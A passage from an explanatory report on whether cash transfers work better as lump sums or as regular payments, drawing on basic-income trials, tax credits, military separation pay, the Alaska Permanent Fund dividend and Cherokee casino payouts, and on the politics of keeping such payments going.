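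A stream appears to discourage work far more than a lump sum of equal value. The OpenResearch trial's extra $950 a month for three years is worth about $32,000 as a lump sum at 5% interest. American lottery winners in the study by Golosov and colleagues earned $2.30 less a year for every $100 of wealth, which would mean about $740 less a year on a $32,000 prize. Households in the OpenResearch trial earned about $2,500 less a year, a drop more than three times as large.

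Timing may explain much of that difference. A fall of $2,500 a year for three years adds up to about $7,500, and a lottery winner who earns $740 less every year loses about the same amount over ten years. People on a temporary income have a reason to concentrate their time off in the years when the money arrives, especially if they are young and want to study or look after a small child. Someone with a lump sum can spread the time off over decades. The lottery winners were also much older, and the trial began during the pandemic. The comparison is therefore a reason to expect a stream to reduce work more while it lasts, but it is weak evidence about which form reduces lifetime work more.

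The German Pilotprojekt Grundeinkommen, a trial funded by private donations, found no reduction in work. It paid 107 people €1,200 a month for three years from June 2021 and followed about 1,580 similar people who received nothing. All were between 21 and 40, lived alone and had middle incomes. Sandra Bohmann, Jürgen Schupp and their colleagues reported in 2025 that both groups worked about 40 hours a week on average. With only 107 recipients, however, the margin of error on weekly hours is probably at least two hours, so the German result does not contradict the American one. People who live alone also have no partner whose earnings could make up for shorter hours.

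A more recent American trial falls between the two. Alameda, California, paid 150 residents $1,000 a month from December 2023 to December 2025, well after the worst of the pandemic. The City of Alameda's *Rise Up Alameda Guaranteed Income Study* (2026) found that recipients and the control group worked similar weekly hours, but recipients were less likely to work full time and more likely to work part time.

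The trials' results differ more on mental health. In the OpenResearch trial, Sarah Miller and her colleagues found that stress and food insecurity fell considerably in the first year, but that the improvement then disappeared even though the payments continued. Recipients spent more on medical care and went to hospital more often, but their physical and mental health did not measurably improve. The German recipients reported better mental health and higher life satisfaction, and still did late in the trial.

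Both groups received large monthly payments for three years, so the form of payment cannot explain why the benefit lasted in one country and not the other. The Germans had health insurance, started with higher incomes, and saved a large part of the money. In the OpenResearch trial, household spending rose by around $300 a month and debts also rose, so many recipients had no larger financial cushion at the end than at the beginning. A recipient who can save part of each payment builds up a lump sum, and the security it provides may matter as much as the monthly income.

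### One-off grants

In a Vancouver trial reported in 2023, Ryan Dwyer, Jiaying Zhao and their colleagues gave 50 homeless people a single payment of C$7,500 and compared them with 65 others who received no cash. Over the following year, recipients spent 99 fewer days homeless and 55 more days in stable housing. They did not spend more on alcohol, drugs or tobacco. The researchers found no lasting effect on wellbeing.

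The two studies measured different things, which may partly explain why a slightly larger sum up front seemed to make no difference to housing in Denver. Counting days captures how quickly people find housing: someone who finds a room in the third month gains 90 days over someone who finds one in the sixth, even if both are housed when the year ends. Denver's main comparison was a snapshot at ten months, which would miss that difference. But Brisson and colleagues also tracked how quickly people found housing, with fortnightly text surveys, and saw no significant difference between the groups, so speed does not fully explain the different results.

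The Vancouver sample was also small and unusual. The researchers screened 732 people, and 229 met the conditions, which ruled out severe addiction and mental illness. The researchers then lost touch with half of those 229 before the trial began. The result is encouraging for people who have recently lost their homes and have no severe health problems, but it is a weak basis for forecasting what a grant would do for everyone on the street. The trial also did not compare the grant with payments of C$625 a month for a year.

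A much larger experiment with smaller sums had disappointing results. Ania Jaroszewicz, Jon Jachimowicz and their colleagues gave one-off payments of $500 or $2,000 to about 2,070 Americans in poverty during the pandemic and compared them with about 3,170 who got nothing. Recipients spent more for a few weeks. Over the following months they reported no better finances, health or mood than the control group, and their answers to several questions were slightly worse. The $2,000 payment did no more good than the $500 one. The researchers suggest that the money made people more aware of needs it could not cover.

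Balakrishnan and colleagues describe a similar result from a one-off $1,000 payment that GiveDirectly made to low-income American households. The payment had no overall effect on five measures of economic and psychological wellbeing, but it reduced material hardship in very poor families.

The rich-country trials don't show that streams relieve distress better than lump sums. The gains in Newark, Germany and the first year of the OpenResearch trial all came from regular payments, but the OpenResearch recipients had received $12,000 by the end of that year, six times the largest lump sum Jaroszewicz and colleagues tested. That lump sum, $2,000, is less than many poor households owe. No rich-country trial has given people $20,000 or more at once and then measured their mental health, so the best evidence on large lump sums is still the Swedish lottery survey, in which life satisfaction rose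 and mental health hardly changed.

### Tax rebates and credits

Governments have sometimes changed how they pay a benefit while keeping its size about the same. In 2008 the US government tried to revive the economy by sending most households a one-off payment, typically $300 to $600 per adult. In 2009 it gave most workers a tax credit of up to $400 by withholding less tax from their pay, which added roughly $10 a week. Claudia Sahm, Matthew Shapiro and Joel Slemrod asked a national sample of households what they had done with the money. About 25% said the 2008 payment had led them mostly to spend more, compared with 13% for the extra pay in 2009.

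This is the opposite of what mental accounting predicts, though people may treat a cheque for a few hundred dollars as income too. Many workers may also have spent an extra $10 a week without noticing it, in which case their answers would understate the effect of the 2009 credit. The economy had also worsened by 2009, and people who feared for their jobs had more reason to save or pay off debt. The study is better evidence about how visible a payment is than about how much of it people spend.

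The earned income tax credit, a wage subsidy for low-income workers, usually arrives as one large refund after the recipient files a tax return. Tandon and colleagues note in their review that recipients tend to use it for debts, bills and big purchases, and that some then turn to credit cards later in the year. Balakrishnan and colleagues report that splitting the credit into four payments in a Chicago pilot reduced both financial stress and food insecurity compared with the single refund. Both groups received the same yearly total, so the improvement must have come from the schedule or from differences between the families in each group.

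In 2021, Congress temporarily raised the child tax credit to as much as $3,600 a child and paid half of it in advance. A family with a three-year-old typically received $300 a month from July to December and another $1,800 after filing a tax return in early 2022. Zachary Parolin and Christopher Wimer used this split to compare monthly payments with a lump sum. According to Balakrishnan and colleagues' summary, families used the monthly payments to get enough food, while the lump sum did more to reduce long-term debts such as overdue rent and mortgage instalments.

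The halves were equal and went to the same families, which removes many of the usual differences between studies of lump sums and studies of streams. But the lump sum always came second, in a different season and when prices were rising faster. Families that had already received six monthly payments might also use further money differently. The pattern agrees with the randomized trials on food, and it adds a use for lump sums that matters in rich countries. A tenant three months behind on a monthly rent of $900 needs $2,700 to clear the arrears, and $300 a month may not come soon enough to prevent an eviction.

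Regular payments work better for people with debts due every month. Balakrishnan and colleagues cite a study of Americans who claimed unemployment benefit at the start of the pandemic. Those who received it weekly and on time kept up with their debt payments better than those who got about five weeks' benefit in one delayed payment. Part of the harm came from the delay, which a lump sum paid in advance would avoid.

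### What people choose

In the early 1990s the US armed forces had to shrink, so they offered many of their members money to leave. Leavers could choose a lump sum of 15% of their annual basic pay for each year of service, or a yearly payment of 2.5% of that pay for each year of service. The yearly payments lasted twice as many years as the person had served.

A sergeant with ten years of service and basic pay of $20,000 could choose between $30,000 at once and $5,000 a year for twenty years, or $100,000 in total. At an interest rate of 7%, the yearly payments were worth about $57,000, nearly twice the lump sum. The two offers were worth the same at a rate of about 19%, so anyone with a personal discount rate below that should have taken the yearly payments.

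John Warner and Saul Pleeter studied more than 65,000 of these decisions in *The Personal Discount Rate* (2001). About half of the officers and more than 90% of the enlisted personnel took the lump sum. Younger and less educated people were especially likely to take it. The government paid about $1.7 billion less than it would have if everyone had taken the yearly payments.

The choice was real and the sums were large, so this is better evidence about preferences than a survey would be. Most enlisted leavers were willing to give up almost half of an offer's market value to have the money at once. Their reasons are less clear. Someone who is losing a job, moving house and carrying credit card debt at 18% may be close to the break-even rate without being impatient. The yearly payments also did not rise with inflation, required a longer commitment to the military reserves, and depended on the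 government keeping a promise for up to several decades. Some leavers may have found the present value of a twenty-year stream hard to judge, although the forces had given them information about it.

So the choice shows what people wanted in that situation, which may not be what served them best. Warner and Pleeter did not track how the leavers fared afterwards, and the take-up figures would be the same whether the sergeants who took $30,000 started businesses, cleared expensive debts or had nothing left after two years. People offered a universal payment might also choose differently from the leavers, since most of them would not be losing their job in the same month.

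Preferences also differ between people with similar incomes. A mother in the twice-monthly group in Newark told interviewers that she would rather have the money monthly, because she then knew which bills it would cover. Since July 2024, the second phase of the Georgia programme has let 270 new recipients choose how to receive $36,000 over three years, either in equal monthly payments or in smaller monthly payments plus $8,000 on a date they pick. Researchers will be able to learn how offering this choice affects people by comparing recipients with applicants who missed out. They cannot attribute differences between those who pick the $8,000 and those who don't to the payment schedule, because a woman about to start a course and a woman behind on her rent would probably have fared differently on any schedule.

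## How public dividends affect spending, work and health

Most cash trials end within a few years and pay only a small part of the local population. Alaska has paid a dividend to nearly all its residents every year since 1982, and the Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians, a tribe in North Carolina, has shared casino profits with its members since the mid-1990s. Both programs show how people respond to income they expect to continue and that their neighbours also receive.

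A yearly dividend is a steady stream over a lifetime, but each payment arrives as a small lump sum. *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers* (Jones and Marinescu, 2022) puts the average Alaskan family's dividend at about $3,900 a year, or $119,000 over a lifetime in present value. In the life-cycle model, a family bases its spending and work on the $119,000 and changes neither in the week the $3,900 arrives. Researchers can therefore test whether the timing of payments matters by comparing that week with the weeks around it, and can measure the effect of having more money by comparing Alaska with states that pay no dividend.

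### Who receives the Alaska dividend

Anyone who has lived in Alaska for at least a year can apply for the state's dividend, and children receive the same amount as adults. Refugees and foreign citizens with permanent residence qualify, but people who spent part of the previous year in prison for a felony do not. In 2026 the state announced that it would pay nearly 600,000 people a dividend of $1,000 each, plus $200 for energy costs, starting on 1 October, according to *Alaska to Pay Nearly 600,000 Residents $1,000 PFD Plus $200 Energy Relief* (2026). A financial adviser in Anchorage suggested dividing the $1,200 equally between spending, saving and splurging (White, 2026, *How to make the most of this year’s $1,200 Permanent Fund check*).

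The money arrives in October because applications close in March and officials need about six months to process them. The month wasn't chosen to suit the economy, so the payment's effect is easier to separate from other causes. Like a lottery prize, the dividend involves no tax on wages.

### Spending when the dividend arrives

Two economists reached opposite conclusions about whether Alaskans spend more when the dividend comes. Chang-Tai Hsieh (2003) used the Consumer Expenditure Survey, in which American households report their income and purchases, to compare Alaskan families whose dividends differed because of the year or family size. Families with larger dividends did not increase their spending on nondurable goods any more than others when the money arrived, although households did change their spending in response to income tax refunds. Hsieh concluded that people plan well for large,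 predictable payments and less well for small, uncertain ones.

*Excess Sensitivity of High-Income Consumers* (Kueng, 2018) instead used the transaction records of Alaskans who managed their money through an online service. Within three months, their spending on nondurable goods and services rose, on average, by 25% of the dividend. The life-cycle model predicts no such jump. An earlier version, *Explaining Consumption Excess Sensitivity with Near-Rationality* (Kueng, 2015), estimated a rise of 30% for nondurables and services and 70% for all spending, which suggests that many households also buy durable goods with the money.

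Kueng (2015), in *Revisiting the Response of Household Spending to the Alaska Permanent Fund Dividend*, traced most of the disagreement to errors in the survey. Hsieh had measured each family's dividend as a share of its reported income, and Kueng found that too many families reported very small incomes. If a family that earns $50,000 mistakenly reports $2,000, a $4,000 dividend looks like 200% of its income when it is really 8%. The family then seems to barely respond to a huge windfall, and a few such errors can hide a real response among other families.

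The transaction records are more accurate, but people who sign up for a budgeting service are not typical Alaskans. Kueng's results may not apply to the poorest families, or to people in remote villages without easy access to a bank.

The households that spent most when the dividend arrived had high incomes and plenty of cash in the bank, so a liquidity constraint cannot explain why they spent more than half of it within the quarter. Kueng's explanation is that they gain little from careful planning. A family of four that earns $200,000 and receives $4,000 loses almost nothing by spending it all in October. A family that earns $20,000 would notice the difference the following summer, and households with more to lose did spread their spending more evenly.

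Paying once a year therefore leads some people, mainly those who can afford it, to bunch their purchases. This evidence doesn't support the fear that poor families spend a yearly payment within a few weeks. Alaska has never paid the dividend monthly, so it is unknown how much more evenly the same households would have spent twelve smaller payments.

### Work

Nearly every Alaskan receives the dividend, so Jones and Marinescu had no suitable comparison group within the state. Instead, they compared Alaska with a weighted average of other states, a method called synthetic control. For employment, the average included Utah, Wyoming, Washington, Nevada, Montana and Minnesota, weighted so that its employment rate, industries and population resembled Alaska's between 1977 and 1981. They then tracked both through 2014.

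On average, Alaska's employment rate was 0.1 percentage points above that of the comparison states, with a 95% confidence interval from −3.0 to 3.3. The share of the population in part-time work was 1.8 points higher, an increase of 17%. Most of this increase seems to have come from married women. Some people may have moved from full-time to part-time jobs, and others who would not otherwise have worked may have taken part-time jobs.

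Jones and Marinescu suggest that the dividend has two opposing effects on employment. They calculate from the Swedish lottery results that the extra income alone should lower the employment rate by 1.7 points. But Alaskans also spend the money in local shops and restaurants, which then need more staff. Estimates from other research imply that this raises employment by about 1.0 point. The explanation is plausible, but the confidence interval includes the full 1.7-point fall, so the study rules out only a large drop in employment.

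The timing of the dividend's introduction also makes such a comparison harder. Bibler, Guettabi and Reimer point out in *Universal Cash Transfers and Labor Market Outcomes* (2023) that the Trans-Alaska oil pipeline had been completed only five years earlier, and that the state had abolished its income tax in 1980. The tax had taken up to 14.5% of income, so its repeal gave people a reason to work more, which could have hidden any fall in employment caused by the dividend.

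To avoid these problems, Bibler and colleagues studied the months around each payment from 1994 to 2017. Alaskan employment always drops after the summer, so they compared autumns and winters in years with larger and smaller dividends. For each extra $1,000 per person, employed women worked 1.26 fewer hours a week from October to February, or about 27 fewer hours in all. Women with a child of five or younger cut their hours by more than two a week. Men's hours did not change significantly, but the share of men with a job rose by 1.7 percentage points for the rest of the year, which Bibler and colleagues attribute to extra spending in the local economy. Total hours fell by 1.9% for about five months, equivalent to 0.8% over a full year.

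No other state had as large a fall in women's hours or as large a rise in men's employment in the same months, which makes coincidence less likely. But the study is based on only 24 payments, and its margins of error are probably too narrow because they were calculated as if households were independent observations, even though the dividend varied only by year.

Feinberg and Kuehn (2018) compared families that received different total dividends and found larger reductions in work, among both men and women. Bibler and colleagues object that the totals differed because of family size, and that people with three children may work different hours from people with one for many reasons besides the dividend.

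Bibler and colleagues' result is relevant to the form of payment because the women cut their hours after the money arrived and returned to normal by March. A monthly dividend might spread the same reduction over the year or make it smaller, but the study can't show which. Jones and Marinescu instead estimate the effect of a permanent dividend compared with none.

### Deaths and crime after payday

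If people travel, drink and shop more when they have just been paid, more of them may have accidents or heart attacks. Evans and Moore (2011), in *The short-term mortality consequences of income receipt*, compared weekly deaths in Alaska with those in the rest of the United States around the dividend payments of 2000 to 2006. In the areas around Anchorage, Fairbanks and Juneau, deaths were 13% higher in the week when the state deposited the dividends. That is about four more than the usual 33, and the result is significant only at the 10% level. The increase for the whole state was 9% (p = 0.12).

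Statewide deaths then fell below the expected level in the second and third weeks, and the four-week total showed no increase. Some people who died in payment week may have been so ill that they would have died later that month anyway. In urban areas the four-week total stayed above normal, but the margin of error was too wide to conclude much from it. All of these estimates are limited because they rest on only seven payments in a state with few deaths.

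Evans and Moore had better evidence from the one-off tax rebates of 2001. The US Treasury mailed the cheques over ten weeks, in an order set by an effectively random digit of each taxpayer's social security number. Deaths among people aged 25 to 64 rose by 2.7% in the week the cheques arrived and fell by a similar amount two weeks later.

More frequent payments would not necessarily prevent such deaths. The US armed forces pay their members twice a month, and in counties with many military personnel, deaths among people aged 17 to 29 rose by about 10% in the week after the mid-month payday. Among pensioners, who receive social security monthly, the increase was only half a percent. Pensioners seem to have been less active when money ran short and then returned to normal, so shorter gaps between payments might help them.

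More recent data from Alaska suggest otherwise. *Cash transfers do not increase traumatic injury and mortality* (Steedle, Pickett and colleagues, 2026) examined hospital records of serious injuries and all reported deaths from 2009 to 2019. According to the Juneau Independent, neither serious injuries nor deaths from unnatural causes increased between one week and one month after payment, in the cities or elsewhere. Evans and Moore counted deaths from every cause, including heart disease, so both studies could be right. Still, the newer study covers more payments and makes it less likely that the dividend causes many fatal accidents.

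The evidence on crime is more precise because police record far more incidents than deaths. *Universal Cash and Crime* (Watson, Reimer and Guettabi, 2019) used daily records from Anchorage between 2000 and 2016 to compare the days after payment with the levels expected at that time of year. Substance-abuse incidents were 14% higher on the day after payment and 10% higher over the following four weeks. Property crime fell by 8%, and violent crime did not change.

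A 10% increase for four weeks adds less than 1% to a year's total, and Watson and colleagues estimate that the additional crime costs a very small share of the money paid out. The main weakness of this evidence is that police records include only what people report and officers notice. If police patrol more heavily in dividend week, for example, they will find more drunk people even if drunkenness hasn't increased.

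These results reflect the timing of payments, since the city had the same dividend programme all year. They suggest that a larger single payment could do more harm. An earlier manuscript by Watson and colleagues estimated that a 10% larger dividend led to 2% more substance-abuse incidents in the first week and 4% more violent incidents on the day of payment, with no further fall in property crime. But monthly payments may not be safer, since the same manuscript found that substance-abuse incidents were three times as responsive to the size of monthly food-stamp payments as to the size of the dividend. Food stamps go only to poor households, so the difference may be due to who receives them.

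### Casino dividends for Cherokee families

The Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians pays half of its net casino profits to its members, in two instalments a year. In 2010 each member's share was $7,347, according to *Eastern Band teaches teenagers how to manage gaming payment*. Adults receive a steady stream of payments, while children's shares are invested in the Minors' Trust Fund and paid to them as a large sum at the start of adult life. Several other tribes with casinos have the same arrangement, as Gibson, Hearty and Craig (2020) note in *The public health effects of interventions similar to basic income*.

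Researchers can measure how the payments affected children because a health survey, the Great Smoky Mountains Study, had started following 1,420 local children in 1993. About a quarter of them were American Indian. When the payments began a few years later, only Cherokee families received them.

Jane Costello and her colleagues (2003) compared children whose families had moved out of poverty with those who had stayed poor and those who had never been poor. Before the casino opened, both groups of poor children had more psychiatric symptoms than the children who had never been poor. Afterwards, the children who were no longer poor had about as few symptoms as those who had never been poor. Their defiant and antisocial behaviour decreased, but their anxiety and depression did not change. However, families that escape poverty may differ from those that stay poor, and the casino also created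 jobs.

Randall Akee and his colleagues (2010) compared Cherokee children who were young when the payments began with older ones, and used the same age gap among non-Indian children to account for other changes over time. In the poorest households, an extra $4,000 a year led to about one more year of schooling by age 21 and made 16- and 17-year-olds 22% less likely to have committed a minor crime. Parents did not work less. In a later follow-up, people whose families had received payments had less anxiety and depression at ages 25 and 30, especially where the payments had been largest and lasted longest (Fine and Gipsman, 2022, *Childhood cash supplementation program may improve outcomes into adulthood*).

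None of the comparison groups received a lump sum of equal value, so these results don't show whether paying families a stream works better. The children's own trust funds also make the results harder to interpret. A child who was 12 when the payments started had about six years of shares in the fund by age 18, compared with two years for a child who was 16. The younger children thus had both more years of extra family income and a larger grant, and either could have helped them as adults. The tribe also made teenagers without a high-school diploma wait until 21 for their money, which gave them a good reason to stay in school whatever their parents received.

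An Alaskan study has the same limitation. *Effects of Universal and Unconditional Cash Transfers on Child Abuse and Neglect* (Bullinger, Packham and Raissian, 2023) compared families that received larger and smaller dividends soon after a birth. An extra $1,000 in a child's first few months made the child 10% less likely to be referred to child protection services by age three. This is evidence that money helps parents of newborns, but it applies equally to a one-off birth grant and a yearly dividend.

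Large casino payments appear to have led to some fatal accidents among Cherokee adults. Tim Bruckner, Ryan Brown and Claire Margerison-Zilko (2011) studied monthly deaths from 1990 to 2006 and found that the risk of accidental death in months with large payments was 2.6 times the level expected from other months (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 4.5). Interviews and surveys suggested that people drove more and used more alcohol and drugs after they were paid. The tribe has only about 14,000 members, so the estimate depends on a small number of deaths. By 2010 each half-yearly payment averaged nearly $3,700, about two to four times a typical Alaskan dividend, which may partly explain why the effect was so much larger than any in the Alaskan data.

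### How the tribe came to stage the payout

By 2016, a Cherokee teenager who finished high school received about $130,000 after tax, more than the $80,000 stake that Ackerman and Alstott had proposed. Federal tax took another $40,000 because the whole sum counted as one year's income. *Staggered payments for Cherokee Minors’ Fund* (*Smoky Mountain News*, 2016) reports that the tribe's vice chief, Richie Sneed, told the council that most young people bought a car for $40,000 or $50,000, wrecked it without insurance and had nothing left. This was his impression, and the article gives no figures on how many people lost their money.

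The Junaluska Leadership Council, a group of Cherokee high-school students, pushed for the change. The students spent years studying the question and surveying opinion, then proposed four payments at ages 18, 21, 25 and 30. The tribal council thought 30 was too late and settled on three payments. One council member, Teresa McCoy, argued that teenagers with children of their own might need the money at once, and wanted each person to choose. Principal Chief Patrick Lambert replied that tax law made this impossible, because anyone with the right to take the whole sum at 18 would owe tax on all of it that year, even if they left it in the fund.

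The *Smoky Mountain News* put the gain from taking three payments instead of a lump sum at about $109,000 a person. The tax bill was only $40,000, so most of the gain must have been investment returns on money that stayed in the fund longer. Someone who invested the lump sum could have earned much of that too.

The council has since changed the schedule twice. The table's sources are the tribe's *Ordinance No. 38* (2015); McKie (2024), *Dinilawigi (Tribal Council) changes Minors Fund Distribution plan*; and the tribe's *EBCI Minors Trust Fund GenWell Program Summary* (2026).

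| Rules in force | Ages at payment | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Before the 2016 reform | 18 with a diploma, otherwise 21 | Whole balance |
| After the 2016 reform | 18, 21 and 25 | At most $25,000 at 18 and at 21, then the rest |
| From January 2025 | 18, 20, 22, 24 and 25 | At most $50,000 each time, then the rest at 25 |
| Since April 2026 | Once a year from 18, on request | Up to $60,000 free of federal income tax in 2026; whole balance available from 25 |

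The 2016 reform split the lump sum somewhat, but mainly delayed it. A person with $170,000 in the fund would have received $50,000 by 21 and at least $120,000 at 25. This kept teenagers from spending everything at once, but left too little for someone who wanted to buy a house at 22. The council later moved to five payments, saying young people would get their money sooner and save over $25,000 more in tax.

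Under the 2026 rules, most payments count as general welfare support, which the federal government does not tax. Young adults can now withdraw money every year or leave it invested until they are 65, which is close to the choice McCoy had asked for. Those under 20 still need a diploma or equivalent and must complete an online course on money. People can also apply early for money for housing, education or healthcare if they can prove what it is for.

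Spreading the payments also leaves people less exposed to a fall in the market just before a single payout date. The *Smoky Mountain News* reported on a lawsuit claiming that 138 young members each lost about $22,000 in 2008 because the fund's managers had not moved their money into a safe account in the last year before the payout.

No published study appears to compare Cherokee members who turned 18 just before the 2016 reform took effect with those who turned 18 just after. Such a study could show whether paying the money in stages left people with more savings, more education or fewer debts by age 30. The 2026 rules will be harder to evaluate, because people who withdraw everything at 25 will differ in many ways from those who leave the money invested.

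## Which public payments lasted and which did not

The Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians changed its payout schedule for young members three times in about ten years. Some politicians will want to change any payment that runs for decades, and people disagree about whether lump sums or steady streams are safer from them.

One argument for the lump sum is that a government can cut a stream by passing a smaller budget, but to recover a grant it has already paid, it would have to raise taxes or reduce other benefits. The opposing argument is that a stream is safer because its recipients will defend it. Someone who expects $1,030 next year has a reason to vote against a politician who would abolish the payment, while someone who received $20,600 five years ago does not, and may not mind if the government closes the scheme to younger people.

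A lump sum is safe only for people who have already received it. A grant for everyone who turns 21 pays each recipient once, but the government has to fund it every year and can stop doing so.

Political scientists call it policy feedback when an existing policy changes what people want from government and how hard they fight for it. In the 1990s Paul Pierson argued that cutting benefits is harder than creating them, because the people who lose benefits notice at once while the savings are spread thinly among taxpayers. Andrea Campbell later traced how Social Security, the US public pension, turned older Americans into unusually active voters and letter-writers, especially those on low incomes, who depended on it most. When President Ronald Reagan proposed sharp cuts to early-retirement pensions in 1981, the Senate voted 96 to 0 against them.

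Temporary benefits can affect political behaviour too. Suzanne Mettler found that American veterans who had studied under the GI Bill, which paid for a few years of education after the Second World War, were more active in politics and civic groups than similar veterans who had not. But they had no further payments of their own to protect.

### How Alaska protected its fund but not its dividend

Alaska's voters created the Permanent Fund in 1976 by amending the state constitution. At least 25% of the state's mineral royalties and similar revenue must go into the fund, and the state may use the principal only for income-producing investments. The constitution otherwise bans earmarking revenue, which its framers thought took too much control away from the legislature and governor. According to the Alaska Supreme Court's *Wielechowski v. State of Alaska* (2017), the exception for the fund was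 meant to save for the future and to prevent wasteful spending of the large oil revenues the state expected.

The amendment sends the fund's income to the general budget "unless otherwise provided by law" and does not mention a dividend, so the dividend rests on ordinary statutes. The Alaska Permanent Fund Dividend Division's *Historical Timeline* records that the first statute, in 1980, would have paid every adult $50 for each year of residence since Alaska became a state in 1959. The US Supreme Court struck it down because it treated newer residents unequally. The legislature replaced it with equal payments, and the first $1,000 cheques went out in June 1982.

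The payout rule that followed takes 21% of the fund's total net income over five years, assigns half of that to dividends and divides it among eligible residents:

Dividend = ½ × 0.21 × (*N*₁ + *N*₂ + *N*₃ + *N*₄ + *N*₅)/*E*

Each *N* is one year's net income, and *E* is the number of people eligible. If the fund earned $5 billion a year for five years and 625,000 people qualified, each would receive $4,200. If it earned nothing in one of those years, the dividend would fall by a fifth, to $3,360. The formula spreads the effect of a bad year over five dividends instead of eliminating one.

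Alaska followed its dividend formula for more than thirty years, and in a 1999 advisory vote, 83% of voters opposed using part of the fund's earnings to help balance the state budget. In 2016, after oil prices collapsed, the legislature approved the roughly $1.36 billion in dividends that the formula required, but Governor Bill Walker vetoed nearly half of it. Overriding the veto would have taken three quarters of all legislators, and they did not hold a vote. Each person received $1,022 instead of about $2,000.

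One serving and two former legislators sued, arguing that the 1976 amendment allowed the dividend formula to move money automatically, with no yearly vote for a governor to veto. In 2017 the Alaska Supreme Court ruled against them because the amendment made an exception only for money going into the fund, not for money coming out. The Associated Press (2017) reported that Walker called the veto the hardest decision of his time as governor but said future dividends depended on it.

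### Yearly bargaining since the veto

In 2018 the legislature began using the fund's earnings to pay for public services as well as dividends. It capped the total yearly draw for both at a percentage of the fund's average market value over five years, initially 5.25% and 5% since July 2021. But legislators did not change the dividend formula, as Bailey (2018) noted in *Legislature passes Permanent Fund bill*.

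The two laws are hard to reconcile. The fund held $83 billion in 2025, and five percent of that is about $4.2 billion. Paying 625,000 people dividends of $3,800 each would use about $2.4 billion and leave $1.8 billion for services. Dividends of $1,000 would leave $3.5 billion.

Neither law binds the legislature. The Alaska Department of Law advised Walker in *SB 26* (2018) that the limits were only a guide for future legislatures. One legislator, Sam Kito III, pointed out that the vote took place on the 113th day of a session that by law should last 90, according to the Juneau Empire's *Alaska Legislature passes landmark bill spending Permanent Fund*. Since then, legislators have ignored the dividend formula every year but have mostly kept to the limit on the draw. They have a reason to treat the two differently, because a smaller dividend frees money for schools this year, while a larger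 draw leaves less for every later budget.

The table compares payments with what the formula would have produced. The amounts paid up to 2019 come from the Alaska Department of Revenue's *Summary of Dividend Applications & Payments*. The formula figure for 2025 comes from *Alaskans get money every year from the state's oil wealth fund* (Bohrer, 2025), and the one for 2026 comes from *PFD cuts leave money on the table* (Keithley, 2026). Keithley campaigns for larger dividends.

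| Year | Paid per person | Under the formula |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | $2,072 | $2,072 |
| 2016 | $1,022 | about $2,000 |
| 2019 | $1,606 | about $3,000 |
| 2025 | $1,000 | about $3,800 |
| 2026 | $1,000, plus $200 for energy costs | about $3,900 |

Alaska's dividend averaged $1,432 a year from 2006 to 2015 and $1,473 from 2016 to 2025, including some energy relief. But US consumer prices were about a quarter higher in the later decade, so the average payment bought about a sixth less. The 2025 dividend was the smallest in the state's history after inflation, according to KMXT's *The 2025 Alaska Permanent Fund dividend will be $1,000* (2025). The fund itself grew from $66 billion in 2019 to $83 billion in 2025.

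The fund has proved safer than the dividend, partly because the law protects it better. Spending the principal would require another constitutional amendment, which needs approval from two thirds of each chamber and a majority of voters. A single governor was able to cut the dividend when the legislature failed to overrule him. The *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* would leave its payout open to the same kind of cut, because Congress would have to appropriate the money.

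The dispute over Alaska's dividend had partly subsided by 2025. Governor Mike Dunleavy proposed dividends of roughly $3,900, but the dividend's size was not contentious among the legislators negotiating the budget, according to Alaska Public Media's *Alaska Legislature finalizes $1,000 PFD, vote expected as soon as Tuesday* (2025). In 2026 a House committee added a dividend of about $3,800 to its budget while Senate leaders held out for $1,000, according to KMXT's *Alaska Senate leaders still aiming for $1,000 dividend despite high oil prices* (2026). The final amount was the Senate's $1,000 plus $200 from unexpected oil revenue.

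The governor-elect, Jonathan Kreiss-Tomkins, wants to amend the constitution's rules for the fund. The constitution now protects the principal but not the separate account that holds the earnings. Merging the two would let the state keep drawing its 5% after years of poor returns. In *The fiscal amendment* (2026), Keithley objects that this would protect government spending at the expense of principal that is now untouchable. Keithley would accept the merger only with a spending cap and a constitutional right to a dividend, and favours reserving half of each year's draw for residents, as a legislative working group recommended in 2021. Keithley estimates that this would still pay about 29% less than the old formula between 2028 and 2036. Kreiss-Tomkins has said he would consider protecting the dividend as part of a wider compromise that also raises new revenue.

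### What Alaskans would give up for the dividend

If recipients defend a stream of payments, they should be willing to pay something to keep it. Alaska is a good place to test this because it has no state income tax or general sales tax and could introduce one to fund its payments.

The most favourable evidence is a 2017 survey of 1,004 Alaska voters for the Economic Security Project, a group that promotes basic income. *Executive Summary of Findings from a Survey of Alaska Voters* (Harstad 2017) reports that 58% would rather pay for services with a state tax and 27% with part of the Permanent Fund. In 2008 the split was 52% to 30%. Omidyar Network, one of the group's funders, adds that 64% would rather raise state income taxes than end the dividend, up from 29% in 1984, an increase that policy feedback predicts as payments continue.

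Voters were less supportive of raising taxes instead of cutting the dividend when the tax would fall on them. Given a choice between halving the dividend and reducing the oil industry's tax credits, they chose reducing the credits by a margin of about four to one. When the alternative was an income tax on people earning over $100,000, they chose the tax by only about four to three.

Polls for other sponsors show less readiness to pay. Americans for Prosperity Alaska, which opposes higher taxes, polled 402 voters on how the state should fund public employees' pensions (*Alaska Voter Opinion Survey Topline Results*, 2025). A smaller dividend and a sales tax were each opposed by 55%, and an income tax by 68%. In a 2021 poll described in The Cordova Times, 53% opposed writing the dividend into the constitution if it required new taxes, and respondents split evenly if it required spending cuts.

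The results differ partly because the 2017 survey made people choose, whereas the 2025 poll let them reject every option, and many did. In a 2019 poll for Dunleavy's office, 52% said the state needed more taxes and 54% opposed diverting part of the dividend to services, according to Alaska Public Media's *Even before vetoes, poll by anti-tax Gov. Dunleavy shows Alaskans, narrowly, favoring* (2019). Legislators who read such polls could reasonably conclude that any decision would anger about half the public. Cutting the dividend at least required no new tax office or tax returns.

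Cutting the payment also takes the same amount from rich and poor. In 2026 the gap between the formula and the payment was about $2,700 a person, or $10,800 for a family of four. That is 27% of an income of $40,000 and about 5% of one of $200,000. A tax that took $10,800 from the higher-income family and nothing from the lower-income one would have met opposition from people with more money and political influence. This may help explain why the payment was easier to cut than one would expect, given that almost everyone received it.

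Alaskans are more protective of the fund itself. In the 2017 survey, 62% said the state should never touch the principal, and 31% regarded it as a reserve for a crisis. Supporters of the dividend have long argued that it gives residents a reason to protect the fund. The surveys are consistent with that but cannot show how Alaskans would feel about a fund that had never paid them.

#### An offer to buy out the dividend

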